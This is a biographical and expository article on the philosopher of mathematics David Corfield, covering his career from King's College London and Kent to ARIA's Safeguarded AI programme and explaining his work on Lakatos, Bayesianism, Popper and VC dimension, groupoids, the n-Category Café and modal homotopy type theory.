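# David Corfield: a philosopher of mathematics from King's College London and Kent to ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

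## Education, early posts and collaborators, to 2007

David Corfield is a British philosopher who argues that philosophers should study mathematics as mathematicians practise it, and should use category theory, a mathematical language of arrows and how they combine, as a tool in philosophy. He taught at the University of Kent from 2007 to 2024, then worked on a publicly funded British AI safety programme, and in September 2026 became a researcher at Charles University in Prague.

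| Dates | Degree or post | Place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the doctorate | BA in mathematics | University of Cambridge |
| To 1996 | MSc, then PhD | King's College London |
| Mid-1990s to 2007 | Temporary posts | Leeds, Cambridge, King's College London (2001), Oxford (2003) |
| By October 2005 to at least February 2007 | Researcher on the philosophy of statistical learning theory | Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, Tübingen |
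| 2007 to July 2024 | Lecturer; senior lecturer from 2009 or 2010 | University of Kent |
| From October 2024 | Independent researcher with funding from Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | UK |
| From September 2026 | Researcher on a two-year grant | Charles University, Prague |

Sources differ on when Kent promoted him. The bookseller Abbey's gives 2009 on its page for *Modal Homotopy Type Theory*, and other biographies give 2010. On his web page *David Corfield*, Corfield (2009) still described himself as a lecturer, which fits either year. Sources also differ slightly on the date of his doctorate. His thesis is dated 1996, but in May 2007 Corfield wrote that he had received his PhD twelve years earlier, in a reply to *Congratulations to David!*, a post by the mathematician John Baez (2007).

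Corfield (2024) recalled in *Moving On From Kent* that he spent those twelve years on temporary contracts. The University of Kent's staff page, *Dr David Corfield*, lists Leeds, Cambridge, Oxford and Tübingen among his earlier employers. The dates at Leeds and Cambridge are unclear, but in September 2003 he wrote to a mailing list from an Oxford philosophy address (Corfield, 2003, *John Baez on David Corfield's book*).

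### Category theory in outline

A category consists of objects and arrows. Each arrow runs from one object to another, and whenever one arrow ends where a second begins, the two compose into a single arrow. Every object has an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow it is composed with unchanged. Composing a chain of three arrows gives the same result whether the first two or the last two are combined first.

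Baking is an everyday example. The objects are flour, dough, bread and toast. Kneading is an arrow from flour to dough, baking is an arrow from dough to bread, and toasting is an arrow from bread to toast. Kneading followed by baking is a single arrow from flour to bread, and leaving the dough alone is the dough's identity arrow. This description covers only which processes lead where and how they chain together, not what is inside the dough.

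This does lose information, but a definition phrased purely in arrows can apply in places that otherwise have little in common. For instance, the "product" of two objects A and B is an object with an arrow to A and an arrow to B, such that any other object with arrows to both reaches them through it in exactly one way. If the objects are whole numbers, with an arrow from one number to another when the first divides the second, the product of 12 and 18 is their greatest common divisor, 6, because 6 divides both and every number that divides both also divides 6. If the objects are propositions, with an arrow from one to another when the first implies the second, the same construction gives the conjunction "A and B".

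Mathematicians began developing category theory in the 1940s. In his description of the University of Kent's *Seminar on Applied Category Theory* (2023), Corfield wrote that it can represent "anything that can be perceived as a process", including inference. His slides for the same event, *Applied Category Theory* (2023), sorted formalisms by how likely a philosophy student is to encounter them. Propositional, first-order and modal logic were likely, probability theory and set theory were possible, and category theory was "extremely unlikely". The biography in Charles University's February 2026 lecture invitation, *Pozvánka na přednášku „Safeguarding via category-theoretic systems theory“*, dates his own interest in the subject back more than 30 years, to about the time of his doctorate.

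### The doctorate and Lakatos

Corfield's supervisor at King's was Donald Gillies, a philosopher of science and probability who had been a doctoral student of Imre Lakatos. Corfield's thesis, "Research Programmes, Logic, and Analogy: Three Aspects of Mathematics and Its Development", was about how mathematics grows and took Lakatos as its starting point.

Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher who died in 1974, set his best-known work, *Proofs and Refutations*, in an imaginary classroom. The pupils discuss Euler's formula that, for solids with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A pupil then offers a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. The class can declare that the hollow cube was never a proper polyhedron, or narrow the theorem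 to exclude it. Lakatos preferred a third course, in which the pupils use the proof to revise their concept of a polyhedron. They find the hidden assumption in the proof that the hollow cube violates and write it into the theorem.

This convinced Corfield that the development of mathematics is a proper subject for philosophy. In the later essay *Argumentation and the Mathematical Process*, he praised Lakatos's choice of topic "unreservedly", but objected that the method of proofs and refutations explains only how mathematicians modify a definition, not how theories develop in more fundamental ways. The later history of Euler's formula illustrates this objection. Around 1900 Henri Poincaré turned the alternating sum of corners, edges and faces into a quantity that one can compute for spaces of any dimension. This led to a new field, algebraic topology, and not just a better definition of "polyhedron".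 Category theory first appeared in that field.

The "research programmes" of the thesis title also come from Lakatos. In his account of natural science, a programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members refuse to give up, a belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust when predictions fail, and guidelines for what to try next. It progresses while it keeps predicting new facts, and degenerates when it only patches up old failures. Lakatos died without applying the scheme to mathematics, where it is far from obvious what should replace successful prediction. Corfield published two papers on the problem soon after his doctorate, "Assaying Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics" (1997) and "Beyond the Methodology of Mathematical Research Programmes" (1998). The second title suggests that he found the scheme too narrow, but he kept the comparison with science. In his online notes *The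 Philosophy of Real Mathematics*, he wrote that looking for similarities between mathematics and the natural sciences had generally helped him stay close to mathematics as people actually do it.

The logician Moshé Machover was an early supporter of the work. When a member of a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics asked what anyone had written in response to Lakatos, Machover (1997), in *Lakatos*, answered that there was a revival of interest in which Corfield's work was "of special interest". Machover wrote from an address at King's College London, Corfield's own college.

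### Foundations of Bayesianism

Whole numbers factor into primes, and polynomials factor in much the same way, so a mathematician who knows a theorem about whole numbers will expect a matching theorem about polynomials. This expectation by analogy is reasonable before anyone has a proof, but deductive logic cannot settle how strong it should be.

Bayesianism is the obvious place to look for an answer. On this view, probabilities are degrees of belief, which a rational person revises by Bayes' theorem. The new probability of a hypothesis H, given evidence E, is the old probability of H multiplied by the probability of E if H is true, divided by the overall probability of E. Suppose someone gives a conjecture even odds, then runs a check that it must pass if true and would pass half the time if false. If it passes, its probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

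In 2001 Corfield and Jon Williamson, another philosopher at King's, edited *Foundations of Bayesianism*, a large collection on the state of that view. It includes chapters by the computer scientist Judea Pearl on why he was "only a half-Bayesian", the statistician Philip Dawid on causal inference without counterfactuals, and Colin Howson on the logic of Bayesian probability. Corfield's chapter, *Bayesianism in Mathematics*, examined whether plausible reasoning in mathematics can be described in Bayesian terms.

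A well-known obstacle to a Bayesian account of mathematical evidence is that the usual probability axioms require a rational believer to give every logical truth probability 1. By that standard, a mathematician who was unsure in 1980 about Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, would have been irrational, and checking individual exponents could not have raised a probability that should already have been 1. A Bayesian account therefore needs weaker axioms that describe a believer who has not yet worked out all the consequences of their beliefs.

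The editors included opponents of Bayesianism. According to the review in MaRDI's entry for *Foundations of Bayesianism*, the "most striking and least expected" chapters were in the last section, where the economist Max Albert argued that Bayesian rationality becomes empty once a decision maker considers a large enough set of hypotheses, because some starting assignment of probabilities will then justify almost any behaviour. In the critical notice *Bayesianism, Quo Vadis?*, the philosopher Mathias Risse disputed some of the arguments in the fifteen essays but recommended the book to anyone following the field.

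### Popper and learning theory in Tübingen

Corfield next turned to statistical learning theory, whose central problem is also Albert's worry, that a rich enough stock of hypotheses can accommodate anything. He worked in the Department of Empirical Inference at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen with Bernhard Schölkopf, a leading researcher in machine learning. Baez described the role as work on the philosophy of statistical learning theory. The exact dates of the post are uncertain. The earliest item in the Max Planck Society's *Researcher Portfolio* for Corfield is a talk on category theory in Paris on 12 October 2005. On 26 February 2007 he was still "hard at work here in Germany", as Corfield (2007) remarked in a comment under *The Health Book*, a blog post. By late May, a reader congratulating him on the Kent job had called Tübingen his previous one.

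The main product was a paper comparing Karl Popper's ideas with Vladimir Vapnik's. Popper held that a scientific theory gains its standing by risking refutation. Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had founded a mathematical theory of when a machine that has learned from examples will do well on new ones, and Vapnik had cited Popper as an inspiration. The paper appeared first as a technical report, Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2005), *Popper, Falsification and the VC-dimension*, and then as an expanded journal article, Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009), *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*.

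Popper wanted to measure how easily a theory can be refuted. He defined a theory's dimension as the largest number d such that no set of d observations can refute it, so a theory with a lower dimension is easier to refute. For example, the theory that certain points lie on a straight line would have dimension 2, because a line can be drawn through any two points, but a third point may not lie on it.

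The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension looks almost the same. It measures how many points a family of classifiers can classify correctly however the points are labelled. For example, an interval on a line picks out the points inside it. Given two points, there are intervals that pick out neither, either one alone, or both, so intervals "shatter" the pair. With three points, no interval can pick out the outer two without the middle one. The VC dimension of intervals is therefore 2.

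Corfield and colleagues compare the two measures on the claim that a straight line can separate points marked plus from points marked minus in a plane. Lines shatter a set of points if they can separate it under every labelling. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that lines can shatter in *some* arrangement, while Popper's dimension is the largest number they can shatter in *every* arrangement. Lines can shatter three points at the corners of a triangle, but no arrangement of four. At the corners of a square, for example, no line separates plus signs on one diagonal from minus signs on the other. The VC dimension is therefore 3. Popper's is 2, because no line separates three points in a row marked plus, minus, plus. The gap widens in higher dimensions, since for flat separating surfaces in d dimensions the VC dimension is d + 1, while Popper's stays at 2.

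Vapnik's number matters because it yields a guarantee. Let h be the VC dimension and n the number of examples. In its textbook form the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error on the sample + √[(h(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n].

The paper's running example is a flat surface that separates women from men by weight, height and waist size, for which h is 4. At 95% confidence, the extra term is about 18 percentage points with 1,000 people and about 6.5 with 10,000. The guarantee requires h to be finite, and Popper's dimension provides no comparable guarantee.

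Corfield and colleagues consider a defence of Popper's apparent mistake. Real measurements are never perfectly precise, so nobody observes three points exactly in a straight line, and if such cases are excluded, the two dimensions agree for straight lines. Corfield and colleagues doubt that Popper had this in mind, because he gave the theory that planets move in ellipses dimension 5. Three points in a straight line on the orbit would refute an ellipse, so the strict answer is 2, or 3 if one allows for imprecision.

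They find a deeper confusion in Popper's treatment of simplicity. Popper tied the testability of a family of curves to its number of adjustable parameters, but the VC dimension doesn't always rise with that number. Support vector machines, classifiers that Vapnik helped invent, can have many parameters and a low VC dimension. Classifiers that label a point x by the sign of sin(bx) have one parameter, b, and an infinite VC dimension.

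However, the article slightly overstates the sine example. Corfield and colleagues write that these classifiers shatter any finite set of distinct points on the axis, but they cannot label the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 as plus, plus, minus, plus. The first two labels require b to lie between 0 and 90 degrees, ignoring full turns, and the minus at 3 narrows that to between 60 and 90. Then 4b lies between 240 and 360 degrees, where the sine is negative, so the last label is impossible. The argument about parameters still holds, because the family shatters some set of every finite size, which is enough to make its VC dimension infinite. But since four well-chosen points can refute the family, Popper's opinion that sine curves are simple looks a little better than the article suggests.

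The more charitable reading is that Popper was interested in a different activity. A learning algorithm of Vapnik's kind receives its data passively, and the aim is assurance about more data from the same source. Popper's scientist looks for counterexamples. Having found a woman of 60 kg and 160 cm with an 80 cm waist, and a man of 70 kg, 170 cm and 90 cm, this scientist would look for a woman of 80 kg, 180 cm and 100 cm. Finding her would refute the theory that a flat surface separates the women from the men, because the three points lie on a line with the man in the middle. The same reading explains another mismatch. For Popper, a theory that covers more cases is easier to refute, whereas widening the range of cases can only raise the VC dimension, which makes a family of classifiers harder to refute.

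Corfield and his co-authors conclude that only "generous interpretation" can clear Popper of serious mistakes, but that he was chiefly concerned with a different kind of learning, that of the bold research scientist. They still think he left a gap, because he refused to call any theory probable and so could not explain why people trust astronomers' predictions of the next solar eclipse. Learning theory offers the probable *accuracy* of a theory in place of its probable truth, which they suggest "might have satisfied him".

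This last suggestion is the weakest part of the paper. Vapnik's guarantee holds only when new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, but the predictions Popper admired most, such as Einstein's that the sun would bend starlight, concerned situations unlike those already on record. Corfield later wrote about this limitation; the Max Planck Society lists his chapter "Projection and Projectability" in a 2009 volume on what happens when training data and later data differ. Seldin and Schölkopf (2013), in *On the relations and differences between Popper dimension, exclusion dimension and VC-dimension*, return to the contrast between active and passive learning to explain why two such similar ideas differ in their details.

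### Why Do People Get Ill?

While in Tübingen, Corfield also finished a popular book on medicine with the psychoanalyst Darian Leader. He had already published an essay on the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan and mathematics in 2002. *Why Do People Get Ill?* (2007) argues that thoughts, feelings and personal history are among the causes of many physical illnesses, including heart disease, and that medicine has neglected older research showing this. In one of its cases, a diabetic man's blood sugar drops sharply while he is telling a therapist about his son's first communion. Leader and Corfield wrote to the *Guardian* to correct an article that had attributed to them the view that every illness is a message from the unconscious. They also objected to studies that reduce a patient to scores for loneliness or compliance, because such scores miss the conflicts within a patient's life. Corfield remarked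 that if anything connected the book with his work on mathematics, it was narrative, which both patients and mathematics have.

The book sold well at first, reaching 30th place on Amazon's British site, and the novelist Hilary Mantel reviewed it sympathetically in the *Guardian*. Theodore Dalrymple, a doctor and essayist, attacked it in the *Sunday Times*, citing smallpox as a counterexample. Corfield answered that removing a cause need not end what it started, as with a match and a gas explosion. The logic is right, but it doesn't settle how much psychology contributes to any particular disease. American reviewers received the book in 2008 under the title *Why People Get Sick*. Publishers Weekly, which mistook Corfield for a biologist, found it "sometimes stimulating but more often repetitious and outmoded", arguing that most American medical schools had already given up the single-cause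 view of disease that the book attacked.

By then he had a permanent job in the philosophy department at Kent. Baez announced the hire on 25 May 2007, three months after the book came out in Britain, and Corfield wrote that he was looking forward to working with Williamson again.

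## Towards a Philosophy of Real Mathematics (2003): its argument and its critics

Four years before Kent hired him, Corfield set out his programme in a book, *Towards a Philosophy of Real Mathematics*. Its argument has four steps:

1. Philosophers of mathematics attend almost entirely to logic, set theory and elementary arithmetic.
2. Most of what mathematicians have done since the 1930s lies outside these subjects.
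3. The mathematics outside them raises philosophical questions of its own, such as why some concepts succeed, how analogies guide research, what makes an unproved statement plausible and what counts as progress.
4. So philosophers must study mathematics as mathematicians now practise it.

The first two steps are claims about what people work on and are fairly easy to accept. Timothy Bays, in *Towards a Philosophy of Real Mathematics*, a 2004 review with the same title as the book, observes that few philosophers know the fields that win mathematicians their top prizes, such as number theory and algebraic geometry. The logic and set theory that philosophers do know are on the edge of the discipline. Alexander Paseau, in *What the foundationalist filter kept out*, a 2005 essay review, thinks most philosophers of mathematics know more of the core than Corfield supposes, but hesitate to publish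 on fields where they lack expertise. Even if this is the reason, they still publish little about the core of mathematics.

The third step is the contentious one, and Corfield supports it with an induction. Work on number, function and space had philosophical consequences for three centuries, so it would be odd if it had produced none in the past seventy years. He concludes that philosophers have stopped noticing them. This is suggestive, but Paseau recalls a remark attributed to the logician Alonzo Church, that set theory could formalise every argument in Princeton's mathematics building. Perhaps the newer mathematics has brought many theorems but no new kind of philosophical problem. The induction can't rule this out, so Corfield needs the book's case studies to do so.

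Corfield blames the "foundationalist filter", which he defined on a mailing list in September 2003 as the idea that the *only* philosophically interesting aspects of mathematics are those that proof theory, model theory, set theory and the like can detect. Someone can believe that all mathematics reduces to set theory without applying this filter. To apply it, they must also infer that only the theory it reduces to is worth a philosopher's time. Bays notes that hardly anyone draws the same inference about biology on the grounds that organisms are made of particles. Corfield's own argument against the filter was that two theories can need exactly the same logical strength even though only one of them matters to mathematicians, and logic cannot explain that difference.

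### Groups and groupoids

In the book's ninth chapter, *The importance of mathematical conceptualisation*, Corfield examines a dispute of this kind. A group records the symmetries of an object. A square has eight: four rotations, counting the one that does nothing, and four reflections. Doing one symmetry after another always gives a symmetry, and each has an inverse that undoes it. In category theory, a group is a category with a single object in which every arrow has an inverse. Every arrow in a groupoid also has an inverse, but a groupoid can have any number of objects.

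Ronald Brown, a mathematician at Bangor in Wales and a leading advocate of groupoids, uses car journeys to explain how they differ from groups. Round trips from Bangor form a group if driving along a road and straight back counts as staying put. But someone interested in trips from London to Birmingham would have to search for round trips from Bangor that pass through both, and no trip from Bangor reaches Belfast without a ferry. The trips between all pairs of cities form a groupoid, which Brown suggests is the more natural concept.

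The main mathematical objection is that groupoids add almost nothing new to groups. If we choose one route from Bangor to each other city reachable by road, every trip from London to Birmingham corresponds to exactly one round trip from Bangor, which goes to London by the chosen route, follows the trip, and returns from Birmingham by the chosen route. A connected groupoid is therefore just a group plus a list of objects. For example, one with three objects, where the loops at each form a group of eight elements, has 3 × 3 × 8 = 72 arrows. No groupoid has become famous in its own right, as the enormous "monster" group has. In a textbook, Richard Crowell and Ralph Fox counted groupoids among the convenient labels that "serve principally to pigeonhole ideas".

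Brown and the geometer Alan Weinstein reply that vector spaces would fail the same test. Dimension alone classifies the finite-dimensional ones, but nobody thinks linear algebra is empty, because its interest lies in the maps between spaces. They add that groupoids become much richer when they carry extra geometric structure. Corfield had not come across an answer to either point. The reduction also depends on an arbitrary choice of routes, and Alexander Grothendieck, who used groupoids throughout his work in algebraic geometry, complained that such choices can turn a clear description into a useless mess.

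The circle shows what a groupoid can add. Topologists study a space through the loops in it, and treat two loops as the same if one can be deformed into the other. On a circle, each loop then corresponds to a whole number, which counts the times it goes round. Van Kampen's theorem works out the loops in a space from the loops in two overlapping pieces, but its group form needs the overlap to be in one piece. It therefore can't be applied to a circle cut into two overlapping arcs, because the arcs overlap in two separate places. The groupoid form allows a base point in each place, say x and y. One arc provides a path from x to y, and the other a path back. Nothing in either arc makes the combined loop shrink to a point, so going round once, twice or three times gives different loops, which correspond to different whole numbers. Mathematicians already had other proofs of this fact, but the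 groupoid form makes a general method work in a simple case where it had failed.

Advocates gave other reasons too. Weinstein's article used the example of bathroom tiles. An endless tiling has infinitely many symmetries, because sliding it along by any number of tiles leaves it unchanged. A real floor has edges, so it has none of these sliding symmetries, though its pattern still visibly repeats. A groupoid can record that one patch looks like another. Researchers in different fields had also arrived at the idea independently. Heinrich Brandt introduced groupoids in 1926 while working on quadratic forms, and George Mackey later reached much the same concept in ergodic theory and named it the "virtual group". Alain Connes saw groupoids in Heisenberg's quantum mechanics, where an electron's jump from energy level i to j combines with a jump from k to l only if j = k.

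Corfield sorts such reasons into five kinds. A development can make new calculations possible and perhaps settle old conjectures, connect existing fields, reorganise them, open up new ones, or lead to applications outside mathematics. Groupoids did well at reorganising old fields and opening new ones, but had no clear success with a famous old problem. Corfield thinks that mathematicians weigh these criteria differently, and that a bias towards solving old problems delayed the acceptance of groupoids. This is plausible, but the reasons on record come mostly from advocates, because most opponents either didn't use groupoids or objected in anonymous reports on grant proposals. Some opponents may have judged correctly that groupoids would not help with their own problems.

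### Confidence without proof

Mathematicians also have to decide how far to trust statements that nobody has proved. In his 2001 essay, Corfield tested the Bayesian requirement that people be certain of every logical truth, using a bet on the trillionth decimal digit of π. Betting that the digit is between 0 and 8 is surely better than betting at the same odds that it is 9. But if the digit is 9, this follows from a formula for π, so someone certain of every logical truth would have to prefer betting on 9.

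A common defence of the requirement is that anyone who violates it will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. Corfield answers that this shows only that someone else may know more, which is equally true of bets on an election. The bettor deserves criticism for failing to do an easy calculation first. Someone who is 60% sure that 91 is prime should try dividing it by 7 before betting, but the ordinary advice to maximise expected utility already covers that.

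According to Bays, the book concludes that most versions of Bayesian decision theory are useless in mathematics, but sees some promise in the mathematician George Pólya's approach to plausible reasoning. Pólya thought an analogy supports a conjecture in proportion to one's hope that the two fields share common ground. For example, in 1973 Pierre Deligne proved a close analogue of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy* (Nappo, Cangiotti and Sisti, 2022) reports that several experts valued such results above the numerical evidence for the hypothesis.

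As an invented example, suppose a mathematician thinks there is a 50% chance of a common ground. If there is one, the conjecture and its analogue are both true. If there isn't, each has an independent 50% chance of being true. The conjecture therefore starts with a 75% chance of being true. A proof of the analogue raises the probability of a common ground to about 67%, and that of the conjecture to about 83%.

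Pólya specified only the direction of such changes, not their size. Nappo and colleagues note that Corfield defended the Bayesian approach without fully explaining how to apply its formal tools. They supply some of the missing details but conclude that the approach covers only part of the subject. A new proof in one field can count as Bayesian evidence in another, but noticing an analogy between known facts adds no new mathematical evidence. They think that noticing such an analogy instead shapes the probabilities a mathematician starts from.

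The book also extends the problem to physics. Physicists often produce mathematical conjectures by non-rigorous methods, and gain confidence in their physics when the conjectures turn out to be correct. A theory of scientific evidence that assumes perfect mathematical knowledge leaves this out.

### Proofs by machine

Two chapters deal with computers that prove theorems and form conjectures. Corfield distinguishes programs that imitate human reasoning from those that use a computer's capacity for search. One of his examples is the Robbins conjecture, that a weaker statement can replace one of the axioms in an early system for Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Computers first proved it in the mid-1990s. Corfield found the proof "seemingly incomprehensible", because a person could check each step without grasping the whole. He wanted proofs to provide new concepts and techniques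 as well as show that a theorem is true. He reported similar dissatisfaction with the computer-assisted proof that four colours are enough for any map. Few people doubted the theorem, but many felt the proof had achieved little unless someone could link it to other branches of mathematics.

In the 2001 essay he had also suggested that a precise account of plausibility could help theorem provers choose which of a vast number of paths to search. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified its 17 million lines of computer-checkable code in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The result is no longer in doubt, but by Corfield's standard, what concepts and techniques mathematicians can learn from the proof is a separate question.

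### The objections of Paseau and Bays

Paseau's main complaint is that Corfield's attack on the filter is ambiguous. On a weak reading, Corfield only reminds philosophers that they leave out most of mathematical practice, which they already know. On a strong reading, he says that nobody should pursue general questions such as what mathematical truth is, and Paseau finds nothing in the book to support that. Corfield had ruled out the strong reading two years earlier, when he added to his definition on the mailing list that foundational theories may well be philosophically interesting. The weak reading also has more force than Paseau allows, because a philosopher may know that he is ignoring practice and still be wrong to think that he loses nothing philosophical by it. Paseau suggests that much of the book's material belongs to "methodology" and not to philosophy, which comes close to the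 attitude Corfield was criticising. He is more convincing when he asks what difference the material makes to the traditional questions. An orthodox philosopher could, for instance, agree that good proofs yield new concepts and carry on as before.

Paseau also finds Corfield's account of why mathematicians call groupoids "natural" circular. Corfield gives three reasons: groupoids turn up in many fields without contrivance, they embody a simple, non-artificial idea, and they spare mathematicians arbitrary choices. The second reason explains "natural" by "non-artificial". Bays too thought the analysis much too quick. In *Mathematical Reality*, a blog discussion, Corfield (2008) later compared natural concepts with real classes such as mammals or emeralds. Following the philosopher Michael Polanyi, he suggested that members of a real class keep turning out to have further things in common, unlike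 things whose English names have "f" or "p" as their third letter. This avoids the circularity, but such discoveries take time, and a referee has to judge a new concept before they are made.

Bays's first objection is that Corfield dismisses rival philosophies without examining their arguments. Corfield gave a fuller reason for dismissing them in *philosophy of real mathematics*, online notes from about 2005. He wrote that philosophers learn to translate mathematics into logical languages that can represent truth but not significance, whereas mathematicians want significant truths. That explains why the rival programmes bored him, but it doesn't answer the arguments for any of them, so the objection stands.

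Bays also complains that Corfield describes fine mathematics and then assumes that it has philosophical consequences. Arana (2007), in *Toward a Philosophy of Real Mathematics*, a more sympathetic review, found the same fault in the chapter on analogy, where about six pages of rapid mathematics lead to less than three of analysis. But Arana also provides the best defence, which is that Platonism, the view that mathematical objects exist independently of human minds, could be true without explaining why groups became so important and other concepts did not. The groupoid chapter supports this, because the advocates Corfield surveys argued about whether groupoids were worth using, and none argued that groupoids exist. Corfield identified a real question that the standard positions don't address, even if his own answer was only a start.

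### Whether the argument needs an attack on foundations

Corfield's critics often thought he was hostile to foundational research. The logician Stephen Simpson accused him of this on the mailing list, though Simpson had not read the book and did not plan to. Bays thought this was a misreading, though one that Corfield's rhetoric had encouraged.

The four-step argument does not depend on any such hostility. It requires only that the filter be wrong, meaning that some philosophical questions lie beyond the reach of logic and set theory. Set theory can define groups and groupoids equally well, so it cannot determine which concept serves mathematicians better, but it may still be the right tool for working out what follows from which axioms. At most, Corfield could add that foundations take up too much of a small profession's time, and a philosopher can accept that complaint about priorities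 while continuing to work on set theory. In *Corfield's book*, a message to the same list, Urquhart (2003) recommended the book to subscribers and thought he might agree with it more than he disagreed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by De Toffoli and Mancosu nevertheless gives Corfield's book as an example of the anti-foundationalist camp in the philosophy of mathematical practice, and describes him as continuing the tradition of Lakatos. This camp opposes foundational research, while the ecumenical camp regards its own work as complementary to it. The classification fits the book's call to "dismantle" the filter better than it fits Corfield's own definition of the filter, which would put him close to the ecumenical camp. The entry's example of the ecumenical stance is a 2008 collection that Mancosu edited. The entry also reports that mathematical explanation, a topic that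 philosophers of practice pioneered, is now among the most widely discussed in analytic philosophy of mathematics. This supports Corfield's third step better than his induction did, and it did not require anyone to give up on foundations.

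## The n-Category Café, the Kent years and Modal Homotopy Type Theory

Corfield wanted philosophers to follow mathematics while mathematicians were still making it. He had found a way to do this in 1995, near the end of his doctorate, when he came across *This Week's Finds in Mathematical Physics*, John Baez's online column explaining current research. In *Philosophical perspectives on category theory*, Corfield (2023) recalled thinking that he had "found heaven". About two years after discovering the column, he nervously e-mailed Baez a question. In his reply to Baez's 2007 post about the Kent job, he wrote that he had nearly given up several times, and that Baez had often been the one to encourage him. His 2003 book includes a chapter on higher-dimensional algebra, one of Baez's main subjects.

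On 16 August 2006 the two of them and the physicist Urs Schreiber opened a group blog, the n-Category Café. In *This Week's Finds in Mathematical Physics (Week 239)*, Baez (2006) wrote that all three were fond of n-categories and liked to talk shop where friends could drop by. A 2-category has arrows between arrows as well as between objects, and an n-category continues this pattern up to level n. In the baking example, two methods of kneading are two arrows from flour to dough, and a way of turning one method into the other is an arrow between those two arrows.

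The physicist Jacques Distler provided the software, which could display equations in a web browser. In *The n-Category Café*, Schreiber (2006) presented the blog as a home for the kind of discussion that readers knew from Baez's column. Corfield also hoped, in *Toleration*, a post of September 2006, that public conversation would advance mathematics and physics, and that philosophy would gain at least from observing what it is like to take part in such work. The blog addressed a weakness of his groupoid chapter, whose evidence came mostly from advocates, because it made objections public too. Baez posted the hundredth entry before the end of October, and the n-Category Café was still publishing in December 2025.

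On 28 November 2008, Schreiber (2008), in *nLab*, announced a wiki to accompany the blog, where old discussions were hard to find. In its self-description, nLab is like a research group's lab book, with definitions, seminar notes and unfinished ideas, except that anyone can read it and add to it. The stated reasons for it are "ultimately selfish", because contributors write things down to help their own research and do so in public in the hope that passers-by will improve them. In *Modal Dependent Type Theory*, a research proposal written after his 2020 book, Corfield wrote that nLab had 14,000 pages and over 2 million visits a year.

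The founders wanted nobody to be in charge of nLab, but some requests needed an official answer. In September 2009 Schreiber asked on its forum for volunteers for a steering committee, and nobody replied for almost a month. Corfield joined on 29 October, just after Mike Shulman, a mathematician who would later help develop homotopy type theory. According to its nLab page, the committee existed from October 2009 to June 2026. It dissolved itself because nLab now operates differently and no longer needs it.

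### Categorification and Klein's geometry

Much of the conversation at the Café concerned categorification, which replaces equations with specified equivalences. For example, 2 + 3 = 5 means only that the five letters in {a, b} and {x, y, z} can be matched one-to-one with {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 such matchings, and the categorified version specifies one, such as a–1, b–2, x–3, y–4, z–5.

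The choice can matter even for an equation as trivial-looking as 2 + 2 = 2 + 2. Given the pairs {a, b} and {c, d}, one matching of the four letters with themselves leaves every letter alone, and another exchanges a with c and b with d. The equation does not distinguish them. Finite sets and their matchings form a groupoid, and if we forget the matchings, all that remains of a five-element set is the number 5. Corfield said that one question in his project of around 2000 was whether mathematicians had "just been dealing with shadows" that they now needed to categorify. The process can be repeated, because matchings obey equations of their own. For example, making the exchange twice changes nothing. Replacing these equations with equivalences requires arrows between arrows.

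In 2006 Corfield tried this out in public by asking how to categorify Felix Klein's geometry. Klein's idea, known as the Erlangen programme, was that a group of symmetries determines a geometry. Two of a square's eight symmetries keep a chosen corner in place: doing nothing, and reflecting in the diagonal through that corner. Sorting all eight by where they send the chosen corner gives four pairs, one for each corner of the square. In the same way, sorting the rigid motions of the plane by where they send one point gives all the points of the plane, and sorting them by where they send one line gives all the lines.

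Corfield proposed replacing the group with a 2-group. A 2-group can have arrows between symmetries, so two symmetries can be equivalent in a specified way without being equal. The sorting can then produce a groupoid instead of a plain set of points, so a "point" in the new geometry may have symmetries of its own.

In the 2023 slides Corfield said that Klein 2-geometry "later bore fruit", along with higher Cartan geometry, which extends it to curved spaces. He mentioned Schreiber's work in physics in particular. Corfield took part in the project himself, and his remark doesn't establish how much of the later work depended on the blog discussion. But the experiment went beyond the 2003 book, which examined research after the event, because Corfield proposed a direction for new mathematics and at least one of his collaborators found it useful.

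### Kent

Corfield expected many of his students at Kent to have given up mathematics at 16, and wrote in 2007 that he would have to see whether he could interest them in category theory. He and Jon Williamson also planned a Centre for Reasoning, to connect their interests with those of other departments and attract postgraduates. From 9 to 11 July 2013, Kent hosted a conference called *What Can Category Theory Do For Philosophy?* (Rodin 2013). In his 2003 book, Corfield had mainly asked philosophers to attend to mathematics, while the conference was about what category theory could offer them.

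Corfield also kept up his older interest in how mathematics develops. In *Dynamics of Reason Revisited*, Corfield (2021) reported on a Kent seminar about his "very long-term project" of connecting higher category theory with the work of the philosopher Michael Friedman. Friedman argued that some new physical theories could not be stated until the right mathematics existed.

### The case for a new logic

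Oxford University Press published *Modal Homotopy Type Theory* on 6 February 2020. In it, Corfield argues that this logic does better what philosophers currently try to do with predicate logic, set theory and modal logic. In his blog announcement, *Modal Homotopy Type Theory - The Book*, Corfield (2020) admitted that in a sense he was still trying to interest philosophers in category theory, which is closely related to type theory. He had changed strategy by making his case in metaphysics and the philosophy of language as well as in the philosophy of mathematics.

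In type theory every expression belongs to a type. Fido belongs to the type of animals and 8 to the type of numbers. A proposition is also a type, whose elements are its proofs. "8 is asleep" is badly formed rather than false, because "asleep" applies only to animals.

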